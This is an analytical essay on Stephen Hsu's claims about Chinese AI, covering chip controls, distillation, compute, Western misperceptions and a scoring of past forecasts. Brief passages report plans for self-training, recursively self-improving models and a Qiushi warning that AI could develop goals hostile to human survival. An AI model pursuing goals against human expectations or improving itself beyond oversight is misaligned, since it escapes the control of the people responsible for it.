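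Part of this has a more ordinary explanation. In its accounts for the year to January 2025, Nvidia recorded sales by the customer's billing address. Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue on that basis, but less than 2% of revenue came from goods shipped there. Taiwanese companies also build many of the world's AI servers, so chips sold to them often go on to America inside finished servers. The sales figures that made Hsu suspicious therefore don't measure how much goes to China.

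The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That range is wide enough to be consistent with both Hsu's suspicion and the view that the controls mostly work. Unlike smuggling, renting chips in Malaysia is often legal for Chinese companies.

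The other way to get around the controls is to use Chinese chips. Li said that Huawei's chips were perhaps 80% as good as Nvidia's for inference (running a finished model) but not yet mature enough for training. Alex said that a failed training run is so costly that companies hesitate to switch even to a chip that is equally good on paper. He expected Chinese chips to take over inference first, then the later stages of training, and pre-training last.

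Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. It needs thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly, and Hsu thinks networking gives Nvidia its biggest advantage there. But inference and the later stages of training now take a growing share of AI computing, so he argues that this advantage applies to less and less of it. DeepSeek has already adapted its models to run on Huawei's hardware.

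His reasoning is sound but incomplete. A smaller share of a fast-growing total can still be a larger amount, and every model must be pre-trained before anyone can run it. Huawei must also make enough chips. The most advanced ones require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which China cannot buy. A student at Tsinghua had heard that Chinese companies would soon mass-produce their own EUV machines but called this low-quality information, and Hsu said he had no idea how close they were.

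### Distillation, algorithms and compute

Some American critics say Chinese labs keep up with fewer chips through distillation. A lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which cheaply gives it some of the stronger model's abilities. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid.

Distillation can come close to ordinary imitation. Manus, a popular AI agent, ran on Anthropic's Claude, and Li told Hsu that Z.ai tried to "replicate the trajectory", meaning the sequence of steps and tool calls, and let its own model learn from that. He may have meant training on Claude's recorded outputs, which would be distillation, or writing new examples on the same pattern, which would not.

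Distillation would help explain why Chinese models tend to arrive a few months after American ones. If it matters a great deal, American labs could widen the gap by guarding their outputs better. But it can't explain everything. DeepSeek tested its hyper-connections by comparing its own models with one another, and copied text would not produce that result. Li offered another explanation for much of the catching up. He said that training a good model now follows standard procedures, plus a lot of "dirty work" in collecting and cleaning data. Compared with Meta, Z.ai lacked both researchers who look ahead to the next generation of models and enough GPUs for their experiments.

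Those experiments are central to the argument that compute will decide the race. In *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, Mallaby and Jordan Schneider, founder of the newsletter ChinaTalk, discuss the rivalry. A lab with more chips can try more ideas, serve more customers and run each model for longer on a problem. On this view, a three-month gap between published models understates the American advantage.

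In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He added that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than outsiders had assumed. This supports Hsu's belief that clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because labs need it to find the better algorithms.

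Hsu expects AI to take over some of that search. He said in summer 2026 that models might make discoveries like DeepSeek's on their own within a year or two. A model would propose a change to its own design, test it on a small version of itself and keep the change if it worked. He said this would speed up progress only if there were enough money, electricity and chips. If he is right, a lab's success will depend more on how many experiments it can run and less on how many brilliant graduates it can hire, which would favour the United States.

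## Do Western observers underrate Chinese AI, as Hsu says?

Hsu makes this charge most bluntly in Manifold's *Venture Capital and Technology in China with Bohan Lou*, a 2026 conversation with a Silicon Valley investor who grew up in Shanghai. He said many people who think they are interested in the rivalry never learn the basic facts about China, and blamed "laziness or cope self-soothing". He said well-known founders and investors tell him things about the country that make him laugh, and that some of them visit and are shocked that people there aren't constantly afraid of the secret police. He tells beginners that the system is more like Singapore than North Korea.

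Hsu thinks Westerners know too little about ordinary life in China, underestimate what its AI researchers can do, and misread what its companies and officials want from AI. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't settle the others. For example, an engineer who has tested DeepSeek's models may know how good they are and still picture China as one large prison camp.

Ignorance of ordinary life is the easiest of these to believe. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes very intelligent people around the AI industry who say they are not China experts and then defend American strategy with claims about China. Neither he nor Hsu tried to count such people. In 2024, Hsu also offered kinder explanations than laziness, saying that China is far away, few Westerners read the language, and the country changes so fast that even the world's best expert of 10 or 15 years ago would be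 badly out of date if they had stopped following it.

The comparison with Singapore corrects a caricature of China, but it is more accurate about street life than about politics. Unlike China, Singapore has opposition members in its parliament and does not block Google.

Hsu now thinks the situation is improving, though it is still not good in general. He told Lou that interest in China had reached a "tipping point" over the previous six months or so, at least in some American circles. Lou said he had seen more American founders and investors travel to China in the past year and a half than ever before, and that nearly all of them, including some of the hawks, came back with more respect for the country.

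### Letter from Shanghai

Hsu recorded *Letter from Shanghai* at the end of a three-week trip to China in autumn 2024. He gave seminars there on how information escapes from an evaporating black hole, a subject that takes years to master. He singled out an Indian postdoctoral researcher in Shanghai and a student finishing a doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing as listeners who had understood him deeply. After the Shanghai talk, the senior professors took Hsu to a private dining room while the postdocs and students ate in the cafeteria, so he couldn't continue the conversation.

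His hosts were frank about the weaknesses of Chinese academic life, including the reliance on metrics and powerful professors who push their own former students ahead of everyone else. Hsu called this favoritism "mafia-like" and said it was spreading in the West too. He thought it held China back in the deepest theoretical work, but not in applied science or in building huge experiments such as neutrino detectors.

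The "quiet confidence" came from scientists, investors and business people, who believed that nothing the United States did could stop China's rise. They expected China to do the AI training it needed, and Hsu said the government had national plans to build data centres, make the chips for them and supply the power. They accepted that China might not fully catch up and might have no EUV machines for some years. Many of them told him that the American chip controls had only helped Chinese companies.

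Some people in the industry sound less relaxed. In January 2026, the heads of several leading labs spoke at a summit held in Beijing by Tsinghua and Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu), as ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* recounts. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, told the audience that the gap with American models "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

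### Gwern's reading and Hsu's reply

Gwern, a pseudonymous American writer on AI, took the "quiet confidence" in Hsu's report to mean something close to apathy. Gwern argued that China had no Manhattan Project for AI, and that nobody there would spend a billion dollars on one training run without enthusiastic backing from the top. Gwern expected China to let the Americans go first, then copy the results and sell them more cheaply, as the Chinese carmaker BYD did with Tesla. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024) reposts the argument almost in full.

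Gwern was mainly criticising American policy. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* argues that if only the US is racing, it will easily win, but its victory would shock the Chinese government into starting a crash programme of its own, which might need only about a year to catch up. Gwern asks what the US would do with that year. It could sabotage Chinese labs, bomb them, license the technology to Beijing, or enjoy the economic growth and wait for China to catch up. Gwern doubts that those who want a race have chosen any of these.

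Another forum member, 1a3orn, called Gwern a "somewhat lossy reflection" of Hsu and posted the relevant part of the transcript. Hsu then sent several clarifications to the journalist Garrison Lovely. The three accounts differ as follows.

| | Gwern's reading | Hsu on the podcast | Hsu's clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research culture | Chinese science avoids daring leaps | Careerism hurts fundamental theory, not applied work | The West has the same problem, and China does pursue obvious breakthroughs |
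| State support | No interest or investment in a race | National plans for data centres, chips and power | Government and industry plan together |
| Goal | Follow, then undercut | Not to fall "way behind" | To stay at the frontier |

Gwern was plainly wrong about investment, since Hsu had described national plans in the same passage as the "quiet confidence". Hsu also described teams that work very hard and companies that expect to win any contest that comes down to manufacturing, which is not apathy. But in his clarification, Hsu claimed more than he had on the podcast. A country that "may not fully catch up" and intends to "stay abreast" could well be a fast follower, while staying at the frontier is a more ambitious aim.

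Hsu conceded part of Gwern's point too. He wrote that China has fewer "doomers or singularitarians" than America, especially in top government posts, because its officials are less easily taken in by visionaries.

Gwern's question about winning still applies despite the misreading, because if China is also racing, the American lead will be shorter and the winner will have even less time to use it. The misreading is a bigger problem for Gwern's other point, that America would be creating the race it claimed to fear.

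### What China wants from AI

Both men spoke of China as a single actor, but its labs and its government may have different goals. Gwern's account now looks wrong about the labs. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed himself to building AGI.

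Chinese lab leaders also talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". Some of this talk may be meant to impress investors, but these leaders hardly seem indifferent to the idea.

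Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, told Thompson that Chinese firms are more serious about AGI than most people believe but still see themselves as fast followers. He said they think they can leave the hard problems of safety and security to the Americans and borrow the solutions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats fast following as a deliberate strategy, in which China works to catch up on chips and expects to do best in applications.

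The government's aims are harder to establish. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as a tool for a huge number of industries, and that the main policy, "AI+", promotes its use in manufacturing, science and other fields. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise finds officials preoccupied with wide adoption that they can monitor and steer. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of a two-sided race misleading. But another article in The Wire China argues that a government's keenness to use AI doesn't mean it is uninterested in AGI.

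Part of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, and in 2017 that was a safe reading. Zilan Qian points out in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the 2026 Five-Year Plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, which makes that reading hard to defend. She adds that Chinese scientists mostly expect AGI to come through robots and contact with the physical world rather than through software that rapidly rewrites itself. That approach suits China, which has many factories but few advanced chips.

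The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, has been giving the subject more prominence. In May 2026 it ran *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), in which the head of a government research institute noted that Xi had led two Politburo study sessions on AI. In September, Beijing was still dismissing American talk of human extinction as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Then in mid-November *Qiushi* published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

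According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Other readers think it may be only the journal's own view, and some take the Chinese phrase to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The article doesn't call for slowing down. Still, Gwern's and Hsu's accounts in 2024 gave no reason to expect it, because both described a leadership with little interest in such ideas. The warning is evidence that people near the top take very powerful AI seriously, but it doesn't show that they plan to build it.

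Lovely has proposed a stricter test, under which a government is racing only if it gathers a large share of the country's computing power into projects that it owns or contracts. None of the policies above meets this test. So Gwern was right that China had no Manhattan Project, though Hsu was also right that it had money and a plan.

American officials have also made the opposite mistake to the one Hsu complains about, by exaggerating China's aims. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that members of the Biden administration came to believe the two countries were in a race to AGI and that the winner would dominate permanently. In November 2024 a member of a congressional commission told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely went through the commission's 793-page report and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the parts that urged America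 to build it.

### What a visitor can learn

Hsu usually advises people to visit China and see for themselves. He has good access himself, but the people he meets are far from a random sample. When he visited Shanghai, readers of his blog and listeners to his podcast contacted him and introduced him to senior people at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, who invited him to dinner. He also talks to students at Tsinghua, investors and fellow physicists. These are successful people, and many of them already liked his work. He might have found less quiet confidence among people who were doing worse, such as laid-off programmers in provincial cities.

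The American researchers and writers who toured Chinese labs in 2026 offer a useful check on Hsu's account. About 30% of them spoke Mandarin. One was Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects. Like Hsu, Lambert was impressed by the engineers, whom he found young, practical and without much ego. The two accounts differ on chips. The visitors met researchers who badly wanted Nvidia hardware, while Hsu had heard that export controls only helped China.

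Both reports may be accurate. The export controls hurt labs, which have to buy chips and have every reason to tell Americans about the harm. The controls also deny SMIC, a chipmaker, the best equipment, but they send it customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia. What visitors hear therefore depends on whom they meet, and TP Huang raised the same problem when he objected that the visitors had mostly met startups.

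An employee of one of the labs replied to Lambert's article that rivalry between Chinese labs was real, and that people had perhaps not wanted to show it to a visitor. The employee also doubted that a strong engineering culture was enough to build superintelligence, saying that most Chinese AI researchers have had a narrow technical education and leave social and ethical questions to others.

Hsu sometimes overestimates what travel can reveal. In *Letter from Shanghai*, he called the charge of genocide in Xinjiang ridiculous, partly because tourists cycle across the region for weeks and would notice the tension. But cyclists don't see inside detention centres. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022, from official documents and interviews with former detainees, that China's treatment of the Uyghurs there might amount to crimes against humanity. Visitors to an AI lab also see only part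 of it, since their hosts usually won't show them unreleased models or let them count the chips.

### The record of forecasts

Dated forecasts are a better test of whether Westerners underrate Chinese ability. Gwern's *The State of Chinese AI* (2024) is unusually easy to score because it lists what an "extreme bear case" implied for the next 6, 12 and 18 months. Gwern did not hold this view very strongly and admitted knowing no Mandarin. The bear case predicted "no" to each of these questions.

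| Question | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Did the result that everyone was rushing to imitate come from China? | May 2025 | Largely yes: DeepSeek's R1, though OpenAI had released a reasoning model first |
| Was the world's best AI data centre in mainland China? | November 2025 | No |
| Was a Chinese model undeniably better than Western ones at the hardest tasks? | May 2026 | No |

Two out of three is respectable, but the last two questions only test whether China has taken the lead, so a country in close second would fail both.

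Gwern also expected Chinese labs to keep underperforming and always be "just 6 months behind". Five months later, Hsu put the gap at "six months or less". They roughly agreed on the size of the gap but disagreed about whether it was a disappointment or a triumph for labs with so few chips.

Hsu's guest Lou has since confirmed one part of the pessimistic case. Gwern had asked who would start a company if failure meant repaying investors out of their own savings. Lou told Hsu that Chinese investors do impose such terms, sometimes with repayment due in six to eight years, and that disputes over them end in court. He was surprised at how many founders sign anyway. Gwern also argued that some advanced chips were cheap in China because few people there wanted them, which looks less plausible now that the labs are asking for more.

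Estimates of the capability gap can show more directly whether Western observers underrate Chinese AI. In May 2024, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said America was two or three years ahead of China. That was far too high, since Epoch AI later calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. By December 2024, a month before R1, Schmidt was saying that China had caught up, which overstated its progress.

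Hsu made the same mistake in January 2025 when he saw "kind of no gap" on benchmarks, a claim he dropped within three months. R1 matched o1, the best reasoning model OpenAI had released. But OpenAI had already announced o3, which solved about 72% of the problems on a standard test of software repair, compared with 49% for R1.

Lou described Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in 2026, as a second DeepSeek moment. Well-placed Westerners had less reason to be surprised than they did by DeepSeek's R1, because some leading figures in Washington and Silicon Valley already thought China was only months behind. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, put the gap at three to six months in June 2025, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of "a matter of months" in January 2026.

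Some observers overrated China in earlier years, too. In 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, and some Western commentators took the size as a sign that China had pulled ahead. The model had little lasting influence. That October, Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's software chief, told the *Financial Times* that the contest with China was already over. OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 months later, and Chinese companies spent the following year trying to match it.

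Chinese forecasters can also be too bullish. Fang (2026), in *中国人工智能大跃进的智障逻辑*, mocks a deputy dean at Peking University who said China would certainly beat America in AI within three to five years, partly because of its centrally directed national effort. Fang asks why America leads without one. The forecast period doesn't end until about 2030.

*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects failed predictions to argue that the forum's members had consistently underrated China. One came from Connor Leahy, who campaigns against the race to build AGI and had said that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk. Leahy replied that only American companies had been driving the race when he said it. He compared the criticism to mocking someone in 2008 for having said in 2006 that there was no recession. The post's author had also searched specifically for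 bad predictions, and a similar search could produce a list of forecasts that overrated China.

Besides, forecasters have underestimated AI everywhere. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Suppose a forecaster had predicted scores of 30 for the best American model and 25 for the best Chinese one, and the results were 90 and 85. Both forecasts would be badly wrong, but the predicted gap of 5 points would be exactly right. To show a bias about China, one would have to collect all the dated estimates of the gap that a fixed group of forecasters made and count the errors in each direction, which neither Hsu nor the LessWrong post does.

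Todd's finding also casts doubt on Hsu's criticism of the Biden administration's chip controls. In *Letter from Shanghai*, Hsu said officials had based the controls on a "miscalibrated" belief that AGI was just around the corner. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so the officials may turn out to have judged the timing better than he did.
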